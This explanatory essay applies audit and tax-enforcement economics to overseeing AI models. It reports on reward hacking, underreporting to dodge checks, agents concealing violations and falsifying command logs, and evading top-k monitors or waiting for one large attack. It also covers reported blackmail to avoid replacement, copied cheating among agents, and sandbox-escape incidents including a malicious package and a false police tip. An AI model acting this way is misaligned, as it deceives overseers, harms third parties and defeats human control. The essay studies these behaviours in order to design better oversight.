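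Larger fines also have limits. When Li and colleagues cut the targeted budget in the programming task to 10% and raised the penalty for a caught cheat from −2.5 to −11.5, cheating fell to 2% midway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten steps of further training. One likely reason is that the algorithm rescales the scores for each problem, so no attempt can end up more than 3.75 units below average, however large the fine. Border and Sobel's taxpayers are similarly protected because they can't pay more than they own. When Li and colleagues instead enlarged the correction after the rescaling, a 10% budget stopped the cheating, though they tried this in only one run.

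These results come from models of 3 and 4 billion parameters trained for only 40 steps, so the cheating might return with more training. The audits were also essentially perfect, and a model might learn forms of cheating that a weaker audit would miss.

### Bunching below the threshold

A model can avoid a targeted audit with a fixed threshold by staying below the threshold. Firms respond to such thresholds. In Spain, a special tax unit monitored companies that reported more than €6 million in revenue, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) found that a significant number reported just under that amount. These firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000.

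Economists estimate this kind of response with a bunching estimator. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the method, which began in tax research and uses thresholds where people's incentives change abruptly. The researcher sorts the data into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold, and extends the curve through the bins near it to estimate how many cases would have been there without the change in incentives. The bunching is the number of observed cases in excess of that estimate.

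Wang and colleagues apply this to the gap between the two proxies' scores. They fit the curve outside a window from 0.25 standard deviations below the audit threshold up to the threshold. With targeted audits, the window held 3.7% more answers than the curve predicted, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 7.5%, which only just excludes zero. In a run with random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference between the two runs is 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6.

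The estimate also depends on the curve, which can fit perfectly outside the window and still give the wrong amount of bunching, as an example in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) shows. Huang's *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) proves that, for tax thresholds, different strengths of response can produce exactly the same data, because nobody observes how many people would have been in the gap without the threshold. More data does not remove that ambiguity. The comparison with random audits helps, because a badly shaped curve should produce a false excess in that run too, but only if the scores in the two runs would otherwise have had similar distributions.

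These results are weak evidence that the model learned to avoid audits. Any avoidance was also small, since the share of answers above the threshold rose during training. But it is plausible that a model could learn to avoid audits without ever seeing the threshold. Training favours answers just below the threshold because they keep their full proxy score, while similar answers just above it may lose much of theirs. The model would then be an adaptive violator without needing to reason about the rule.

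### An auditor that also learns

Wang and colleagues could fix their audit rate because their auditor was code. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor as well, so the commitment problem returns. A "solver" model answers questions, and an auditor model earns a reward for each error it catches but receives a penalty for each check and an additional penalty for each false alarm.

Suppose the auditor gains 1 from catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 on each check and loses another 0.2 on each false alarm. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 25% of answers are bad. Suppose also that the solver gains 0.3 from a bad answer and loses 1 if caught, so a 30% audit rate offsets the expected gain. As in the tax game without commitment, some cheating persists in equilibrium. 25% of answers are bad, and the auditor checks 30% of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate to 15%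 but leaves the share of bad answers at 25%.

Training also does not reliably settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues let a third program, the controller, keep changing both models' rewards. It tries eight sets of rewards and favours those that lead to the best results on an outcome objective, a scale the developers choose. On this scale, a correct answer is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1 and an uncaught error −1.

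The method was tested on programming problems with a solver and an auditor of 7 billion parameters each. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. With changing rewards, the share of problems on which the solver offered a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with fixed rewards. Each method had only one training run, and the experiment did not vary the audit rate and the penalty separately, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from deterrence.

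Some of it came from the solver declining more often. On the separate benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards got fewer problems right overall than one trained with a fixed reward. In another version, without an auditor, a solver that earned a small reward for declining ended up declining almost everything. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar "inaction trap", in which every attempt at a task fails, the penalty may be the only signal left, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. The paper proposes pairing each penalty with a reward for doing the task in the permitted way, and showing the model examples of that behaviour early in training.

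## Checks that depend on what a language model reports

Penalties can also lead a model to disclose less about its work, if the auditor uses the model's own account to decide what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study this problem for explanations. They ask a language model to answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input (a "factor") influenced the answer. A verifier can test a rating by changing that factor and asking again. Each test requires another query, so the verifier checks only some of the factors. The checks are meant to deter the model from misstating a factor's influence.

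### A score that rewards honesty

A factor's influence, q, is the chance that replacing the factor changes the answer. The model rates this influence with a number x from 0 to 1. To check a factor, the verifier replaces it n times (three by default) and calculates s, the share of answers that changed. The model loses (x − s)², a version of the Brier score, which is a standard way to grade probability forecasts. It loses nothing on factors that the verifier doesn't check.

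Because s is only an estimate of q, the average loss on a checked factor is

(x − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

The first term is the penalty for a wrong rating and is zero when x equals q. The second comes from noise in the verifier's tests and is the same whatever the model reports. If the verifier checks the factor with any fixed probability p above zero, both terms shrink by the same proportion, so the honest rating is still best.

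In the income tax example, the agency had to audit 57% of low reports because a cheat who escapes an audit keeps the unpaid tax. Here the model gains nothing from a false rating by itself, so even a small expected penalty is enough to deter one. The verifier would have to check more often if the model had another reason to hide a factor. Suppose a factor has an influence of 1 and the model would gain 0.1 by rating it zero. The penalty for that rating is 1, so the verifier would have to check the factor at least 10% of the time.

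### Why checking the important factors rewards silence

It seems sensible to check the factors that the model rates as important. Under proportional auditing, a verifier with k checks audits each factor with a probability of k times its rating, divided by the sum of all the ratings.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a manager must choose between two candidates for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A, a 28-year-old white man, is punctual and has three years' experience. Candidate B, a 35-year-old Black woman, arrives five minutes late but has five years' experience. When asked who is more likely to get the job, the model picks A and rates five factors. The last column shows where a single check would fall.

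| Factor | Model's rating | Actual influence | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 0 | 5% |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 35% |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 45% |
| Experience | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 15% |

With these ratings, the model loses 0.25 on average. If it rates every factor zero instead, none are checked and it loses nothing. Under a rule that gives every factor a 20% chance of being checked, it would lose 0.4 by rating them all zero.

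Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rational agent would rate everything zero. But the agent would be indifferent between doing that and reporting honestly, because an honest report also incurs no penalty here. The tests have no noise when a factor always or never changes the answer.

Rating every factor zero becomes strictly better for the model than rating honestly once some influences lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing either the job requirements or the wording changes the answer half the time. The honest rating for each is then 0.5, but three tests can only give a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the honest rating never matches the result exactly, and the average loss is 0.083. Under proportional auditing, the model incurs this loss whenever it reports that a factor mattered, and avoids it by rating everything zero.

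The verifier could try to fix this by giving a bonus for each reported factor that it checks. The model can then gain by claiming that an irrelevant factor mattered a little. If the bonus is 0.25, a rating of 0.2 for a factor with no influence loses 0.04 when the verifier checks it, for a net gain of 0.21. A higher rating attracts more checks but is further from the truth, so the model gains most from a false rating somewhere in the middle. In the paper's version of the hiring example, the model rates identity and experience at about 0.39 each, though neither affected the answer.

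This inflation increases the bonus only if the verifier can make more than one check. With a single check, a claim about identity would divert that check from the job requirements or the wording, where an honest rating would have earned the full bonus.

### A random floor

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reserve a share α of the budget for checks that ignore the report. With m factors, the chance of checking a given factor becomes

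αk/m + (1 − α) × k × (its rating ÷ the sum of the ratings)

An honest report then beats complete silence when

α × (average of q²) > (1 − α) × (average noise, weighted by influence)

The left side is the loss from silence due to the floor, and the right side is the noise penalty for an honest report due to the rest of the budget. The table gives the expected losses in the altered hiring example with one check.

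| Audit rule | Honest report | Everything rated zero |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% floor | 0.078 | 0.013 |
| 50% floor | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| Equal chance for every factor | 0.033 | 0.133 |

Honest reporting does better here only if the floor takes up more than 45% of the budget. Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was enough in almost all their test cases, probably because most influences in their data were close to 0 or 1. More tests per check also help. With 23 tests instead of three, a 10% floor would be enough in the altered example.

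The condition compares honesty only with complete silence. Zhang and colleagues also simulated partly false reports and found that none beat the truth once the floor reached 10%. In the altered example, however, a partly false report does better than the truth even with a 50% floor. A model that adds a rating of 0.1 for each of the three irrelevant factors draws checks away from the two noisy factors, and its expected loss falls from 0.058 to 0.053.

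Checking every factor at a fixed rate removes this loophole. The verifier could also keep the mixed rule and divide each penalty by the probability of the check that led to it, so that a factor with a 2% chance of being checked carries 50 times the usual penalty. The expected loss is then the same as if the verifier had checked everything. This trades probability for severity, as Becker described, and produces the kind of rare, huge penalty that made training noisy in the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues.

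### Why a tax agency can use the taxpayer's own report

A tax agency that audits only low reports also relies on a signal from the person it audits, but that signal reduces the number of audits without weakening deterrence. One reason is that tax cheats report too little, which makes an audit more likely, whereas a model that reports too little under proportional auditing escapes the checks.

Checking the factors with low ratings instead wouldn't help the verifier, because the model could give every factor the highest rating and again face no checks. Taxpayers don't avoid audits by reporting high incomes, because they would owe more tax whether or not anyone audited them. A model's rating has no consequences for the model unless the verifier checks it, so the model can safely misreport by using whichever ratings the verifier doesn't check.

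*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyzes a related problem, in which a developer sets an AI agent's permissions according to its evaluation results. It assumes that a capable model can pretend to be weak but a weak one can't pretend to be capable. Under this assumption, if more capable models also have aims closer to the developer's, she can do as well as if she knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models have aims further from hers, the evaluation is useless to her, and she can do no better than offer every model the same permissions. The models she most wants to restrict would presumably underperform to look weak.

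### Tests on simulated and real models

Zhang and colleagues first computed what a perfectly rational agent would report, using 4,000 sets of measured influences. These came from five language models, which each answered 200 questions from each of four datasets.

| Audit rule | Honest ratings | Influence hidden | Influence invented or inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
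| Proportional with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a 10% floor, 98.4% of ratings were honest in a smaller sample of 600 cases. Two other scoring rules that reward honesty gave the same figure, so the result doesn't depend on the Brier score.

The figure of 63.1% appears twice, which suggests that about that share of the factors had no influence. If so, the honest ratings under proportional auditing were correct zeros, and the agent hid every factor that mattered. Many of those cases may have been ties, as in the original hiring example, which the program happened to settle by having the agent stay silent. Even a tiny floor breaks such ties, so the simulation probably makes small floors look more effective than they would be with noisier influences.

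The real models were three versions of Qwen and two of DeepSeek, both Chinese model families. In one experiment, they chose a report from a menu that included the truth, all zeros and inflated ratings. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always chose all zeros under proportional auditing and the truth when the checks were independent of the report. But the instructions told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so the result mainly shows that they could read the listed rewards and follow that instruction.

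Without the listed rewards, the models adapted much less, even though the instructions said the verifier would almost never check a factor rated zero. They also chose the truth much less often.

In another experiment, the models reported over repeated rounds and saw their running score and the results of recent checks. Proportional auditing led them to hide more influential factors and lowered their accuracy, but the effect was weaker than when rewards were listed. The effect was clearer in Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two strongest models, which played 20 rounds with mathematics problems and questions about social stereotypes. The gap between the two audit rules appeared early and stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

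Nobody trained these models on the score, so they had to infer the incentive. Training on the score might produce a stronger effect because it would reinforce low ratings directly, much as training may have favoured answers just below a fixed audit threshold.

Incentives also can't make a model report information it doesn't have. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' ordinary reports, made when they faced no audit, averaged 0.965 on mathematics problems, 0.783 on questions about several paragraphs of text, 0.709 on the stereotype questions and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that need common sense. A model that rated every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75 on any question, which is higher than the models' averages on the last two datasets.

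### How much a small floor finds

A floor can be large enough to discourage a model from leaving factors out of its report and still lead to few omissions being detected. One question described a job interview in which John did well on the mathematics and Helen did badly, and asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. Tests showed that its answer depended on gender, qualifications and the wording of the question. It rated gender and qualifications zero, so proportional auditing would never check either. With one check and a 10% floor, the verifier would test gender in one such case out of 50, compared with one in five if it chose factors uniformly at random.

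In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash said that its answer had depended on only one of ten paragraphs, but replacing any of the ten changed the answer. A proportional check would test only the paragraph the model named, so the model's rating would look perfect. With a 10% floor, a single check has a 9% chance of testing one of the nine paragraphs the model left out, compared with 90% for a uniform random check.

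Zhang and colleagues think the model in the second case was mistaken about itself and wasn't hiding anything. A penalty can't deter a mistake the model doesn't know it is making, so a verifier who wants to find such mistakes needs a much larger floor than one who only wants to remove the reward for silence.

### When the audited agent can hide the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' verifier creates its own evidence by asking the question again. But an auditor of an AI agent often has to rely on records of the agent's actions, which the agent may be able to alter. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) study random audits of agents that can both break rules and hide that they did.

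One finding is that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden. For example, suppose an audit finds 80% of violations and the penalty is 20, but an agent can cut the detection rate to 20% with effort equivalent to a penalty of 1. Hiding a violation then lowers the expected penalty from 16 to 4, which is worth the effort.

| Audit rate | Does a violator conceal? | Expected cost of a violation | Share of violations caught |
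|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 0.8 | 4% |
| 10% | Yes | 1.4 | 2% |

Doubling the audit rate deters agents that would gain between 0.8 and 1.4 from a violation. But it also makes concealment worthwhile for the remaining violators, so the auditor catches half as large a share of them as before.

Gans and Holden argue that rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which actions the auditor will check. The developer writes the agent's objective, and so can set penalties far larger than the loss of a reward. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent, audits cover 2% of actions, and an audit finds a concealed violation one time in ten. The chance of catching a violation is then 1 in 500, so a penalty above 5,000 is enough to deter it. In practice, developers may have less freedom to set penalties. In the programming experiments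 by Li, Wang and colleagues, the training algorithm limited how far any penalty could lower a score.

No penalty works if the agent can easily erase all the evidence. Suppose an agent can't complete a task by permitted means, gains 10 points by cheating, and loses 3 points by erasing the traces. It comes out 7 points ahead however large the penalty is. The developer then has to make concealment harder or cheating less attractive, for instance by giving the agent 8 points for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task.

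Gans and Holden apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were meant to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the strings of text they found as proof. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorised means, but a published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had done so. They kept attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat that check, which OpenAI's grader never carried out. Some developed ways to falsify a record of the commands they had run.

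Expecting an audit changed how these agents behaved, but much of the change was an effort to conceal. Giving them credit for stopping might have reduced their reason to continue, though it could also teach agents to give up too easily, as one solver trained by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues did.

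## A deployed AI agent that may attack once

In training, a developer can penalise a model repeatedly. A deployed agent with access to a company's files and servers may do lasting damage with a single harmful action. Its overseer can check 20 of its 1,000 actions, and one of the 1,000 may be an attack.

### Twenty checks for one attack

In this invented example, a monitor scores how suspicious each action is. If the agent doesn't try to hide its attack, there is a 60% chance that the attack ranks among the 20 most suspicious actions and a 50% chance that it ranks among the top 10. An overseer who checks the top 20 therefore catches the attack 60% of the time, compared with 2% if he checks 20 actions at random. But an agent that knows how the monitor scores actions, and can keep its attack out of the top 20, runs no risk of being caught by these checks.

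He could also check the top 10 and draw the other 10 checks at random from the remaining 990 actions.

| Audit rule | Chance of a catch if the agent doesn't hide | Chance of a catch if it can avoid the top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 60% | 0% |
| Top 10, plus 10 at random | 50.5% | 1% |
| 20 at random | 2% | 2% |

Using half the budget for random checks lowers his chance of catching an attack by 9.5 percentage points if the agent doesn't hide and raises it by one point if it does. If he wants only to maximize that chance, he should split his checks when he is between 90% and 98% sure that the agent can avoid the top ranks, and check entirely at random only when he is more than 98% sure.

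Hiding may also limit what the agent can do. If actions that look harmless mostly are harmless, an agent that keeps its actions from ranking among the most suspicious has to give up its most damaging options. The targeted checks would then reduce the damage without catching anything.

The 10 random checks do much better against an agent that often breaks small rules. Suppose it reads one file it shouldn't in every 1,000 actions and always avoids the top ranks. By the formula for at least one catch, the overseer has a 64% chance of catching it within 100,000 actions and a 95% chance within 300,000. On average, it gets away with 98 violations before the first catch. The overseer can accept this if each violation does little harm and the first catch leads him to search the logs for the rest, but he can't rely on a later catch if the violation is a decisive attack.

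Catching an attack is also worth less once the harm is done. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage, and exposing the agent would prevent another 50 later. A 60% chance of catching the attack is worth 90 units if the overseer checks actions before they run, but only 30 if he reads the logs afterwards. Checking in advance would still be worth 30 units with only a 20% chance of catching it, so he should be willing to make far fewer checks if he can make them in time.

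### Checking the actions that could do most damage

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games for AI oversight, which work like the airport patrols. For the agent, this suggests choosing which actions to check by how much damage they could do as well as how suspicious they look.

For example, suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions could each do 100 units of damage, because they delete data or send out software, and the other 990 could each do only 1. Under uniform random checks, an agent that knows the plan attacks with one of the 10, and the expected damage is 98. If the overseer instead checks all 10 and spreads the other 10 checks at random over the rest, the agent does best to attack with one of the minor actions, and the expected damage falls to just under 1. The chance of catching the attack also falls, from 2% to about 1%, so an overseer who judged the plans by their catch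 rates would wrongly prefer the uniform checks.

This plan works against an agent that can look innocent, as long as the agent can't disguise what an action can do. It fails if the agent can build a serious attack out of minor steps.

Kim and colleagues apply the idea mostly to people. In their first proposal, the attackers are workers who corrupt the examples or ratings used to train a model. They cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model, even when the model and its training data were much larger. An auditor who checked 2% of the data at random would almost certainly find at least one of the 250, but would leave about 245 in place. She therefore has to use the first one she finds to track down the others, perhaps through the worker who submitted it. Her advantage is that she can check the data after the attacker has acted but before training begins.

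They also suggest using security games to divide reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. A model may make fewer mistakes in medicine than in coding, but each medical mistake could do more harm. Third, they propose deciding which of several models should handle which tasks. The "attacker" is then either someone who writes malicious prompts or bad luck, which they model as the worst possible failure.

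Kim and colleagues offer these proposals as a research agenda and report no experiments. Unlike an airport, which has a known list of targets, a language model is given open-ended tasks, and a failure may emerge only when several steps or several models interact. The defender must also estimate how much harm each kind of failure would do, including rare and extreme ones, and what the attacker wants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data on attacks are scarce and that a game with a very strong adversary may not describe weaker ones well. An error in these estimates could leave a dangerous action mostly unchecked. If one of the 990 supposedly minor actions could do 100 units of damage, the overseer would be checking it only 1% of the time.

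### Whether a penalty could deter an AI

An overseer who will probably miss an attack might still hope to prevent it by making the agent lose a lot if caught. Let g be what the agent gains from an undetected attack and W what it loses if caught. If a catch also stops the attack, the agent expects no net gain from attacking once the detection rate p reaches g/(g + W), which is the deterrent audit rate from the tax models. At a detection rate of 2%, W has to be at least 49 times g. The table gives the loss needed under each of the three audit rules.

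| Audit rule | Loss needed if the agent can't avoid the top ranks | Loss needed if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.67g | No loss is enough |
| Top 10, plus 10 at random | 0.98g | 98g |
| 20 at random | 49g | 49g |

If the overseer checks only after the attack, the agent keeps its gain g even when caught, so deterrence requires p ≥ g/W. When p is 2%, this hardly matters, since the loss W has to be 50 times g instead of 49. When p is 60%, the required loss rises from 0.67g to 1.67g. If W is smaller than g, even certain detection won't deter the agent.

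An AI agent has no money to pay a fine, so W must be something else it would lose, most obviously its future, since the developer may shut it down. Suppose a model values every day in service equally and expects to run for another year. At a detection rate of 2%, the threat of shutdown deters only attacks worth less to it than about 7 days of service. If the developer plans to replace it in a week anyway, the figure falls to about three and a half hours, so shutdown is a weak threat against a model near the end of its service.

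The developer could also retrain the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild case from February, when the company undid three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. A model that wanted to keep its current aims might regard retraining as a serious loss, since the retrained model would no longer pursue them.

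The agent's largest potential loss arises because catching one copy of the model can expose every copy. If 99 other copies share the agent's aims and each could achieve as much as it could, W is 99 times g, which is enough for deterrence even with 20 random checks. But this loss deters the agent only if it cares what its copies achieve. Anthropic's alignment blog describes cases in which an agent acted against a user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model. These cases make it plausible that an agent would care about its copies, but they don't show how much.

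The risk of losing future opportunities can also lead an agent to wait for a better one. Suppose an agent could gain 1 from an attack on any ordinary day and expects one later chance to gain 1,000. The overseer catches 2% of attacks. If caught on an ordinary day, the agent would lose the later chance, which is worth 980 on average. An early attack therefore has an expected loss of 19.6 and an expected gain of only 0.98, so the agent waits. When the large opportunity comes, the agent has no later chance to lose, and it attacks. The checks deter all the small attacks but not the large one. Until that day, the overseer's records would look the same as if the agent had never meant any harm.

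It is also unclear whether any of these losses would deter a model. In earlier safety tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company attributes this behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, the threat of shutdown may do little to deter those models.

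That is probably a good trade. A model that strongly wants to avoid shutdown is easier to threaten, but it also has more to gain from an attack that would put it beyond its developer's control. Making a model fear shutdown more can therefore raise both g and W.

Penalties in training avoid this problem because they work even if the agent doesn't anticipate them. After deployment, however, the prospect of a penalty can affect the agent between updates only if the agent considers it.

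### What models do when they hear about audits

Current models take information about monitoring into account, though not always as an overseer would want. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, found that a model prompted to maximise its test score and hide that goal never cheated on a set of programming tasks when told a monitor was active, but cheated 16% of the time when told the monitor was down.

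Announcing an audit can also make behaviour worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models had information about a regulation that required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions included the requirement but no penalty, ten models always complied and the other two usually did.

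The researchers then told the models that random audits enforced the rule, that being flagged was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it saves money on average unless an audit is certain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 and from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash. It fell by 4 to 12 percentage points for four other models and stayed at 100% for the remaining five.

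Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Some of the models seem to have treated their fine the same way. An overseer who can check only 2% of actions may therefore do better to state a rule firmly than to explain how rarely he enforces it. In the experiment with the models, however, the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how models weigh a fine on the company they work for, not whether a loss of their own would deter them.

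### Rejected cheats in teams of agents

When a tax agency catches someone, the news may make other people more honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents see each other's cheating. The agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions were not to tailor a program to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

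In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of the 172 that cheated, so it was almost perfect at detection. But other agents then saw those submissions in their team's shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of those agents cheated too.

Publicising a penalty didn't help much either. 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed it as accepted, and 68% still did when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised.

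Vaid offers two explanations. Agents seem to take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. They also learn a working method from the cheat. Seeing a working cheat without a teammate's name or any label raised the share of lone agents who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still learn the method if the reviewer leaves the cheat where they can read it.

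Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents gave no warning, 30% of agents were cheating within a few rounds. Random checks become effective against a violation like this only after it has spread. Five checks would have had only a 2% chance of finding the planted cheater at the start, but about an 83% chance of finding a cheater by the end.

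Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did, provided they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but he has not tested this.

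The experiments provide less evidence about whether a real penalty would deter cheating. Agents whose cheats were rejected were no worse off than if they had been honest, because an honest program also failed the tests. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Not every model responded the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

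Catching one copy of a model cheating shows what other copies may do in the same situation, but it can greatly overstate or understate how often they cheat in other situations. In these results, the same model cheated 7% of the time when alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Incidents in 2026 show how much a developer can learn from catching a single attack. In July, OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been taking part in exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

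The three incidents involved six test runs out of roughly 141,000 that Anthropic searched. A random check of 2% of the runs would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of the six. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic's list of runs with possible internet access was incomplete. Anthropic found that incident in August.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September describes a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which is close to the overseer's budget of 20 checks in 1,000. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found all four incidents again. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of the seven runs involved.

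The search found nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that those transcripts contained no other unconcealed break-ins, but weaker evidence about an attack that would leave no obvious sign of internet access. Targeting works best when models don't try to conceal their actions, and Anthropic saw no sign that these models had tried to.

Catching the attacks did not at first establish why the models had made them. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. By September, it had withdrawn that conclusion and thought instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue with the task.

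In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email address, registered an account on a public software repository and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It can be hard to rank single actions by the damage they could do, because opening an email account and publishing a package are ordinary steps for a programmer.

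Anthropic used the saved transcript to restart the model from points in the middle of the run and change the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also built a simulated version of the test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Detecting one attack therefore gave Anthropic a test it could repeat on other models, although behaviour in a simulation may not match behaviour outside it.

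Anthropic also changed the timing of its checks in response to the incidents. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August, the company described a new classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

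### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, covered less serious behaviour, closer to repeated small violations than to a single attack. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and reached public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The penalty W does little to deter an agent that isn't weighing the chance of getting caught.

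In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

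By then, the police site's own filter had marked the tip as spam and nobody had passed it to detectives, so it could no longer mislead anyone. The filter had prevented the harm before Anthropic's check could. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The catch exposed a gap in the rules and a test that could affect real people. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, they did not rule out submitting forms. The catch did not prove that the model had meant to deceive. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content.

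Anthropic then made changes, mostly to its tests and training. It shut down the automated process that had produced the tip, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began to fix or remove training environments that encouraged Claude to get around restrictions. In tests, the new safeguards blocked every reported case, though one would expect a safeguard built after an incident to stop that incident.

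According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, US officials responded to the report by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models.
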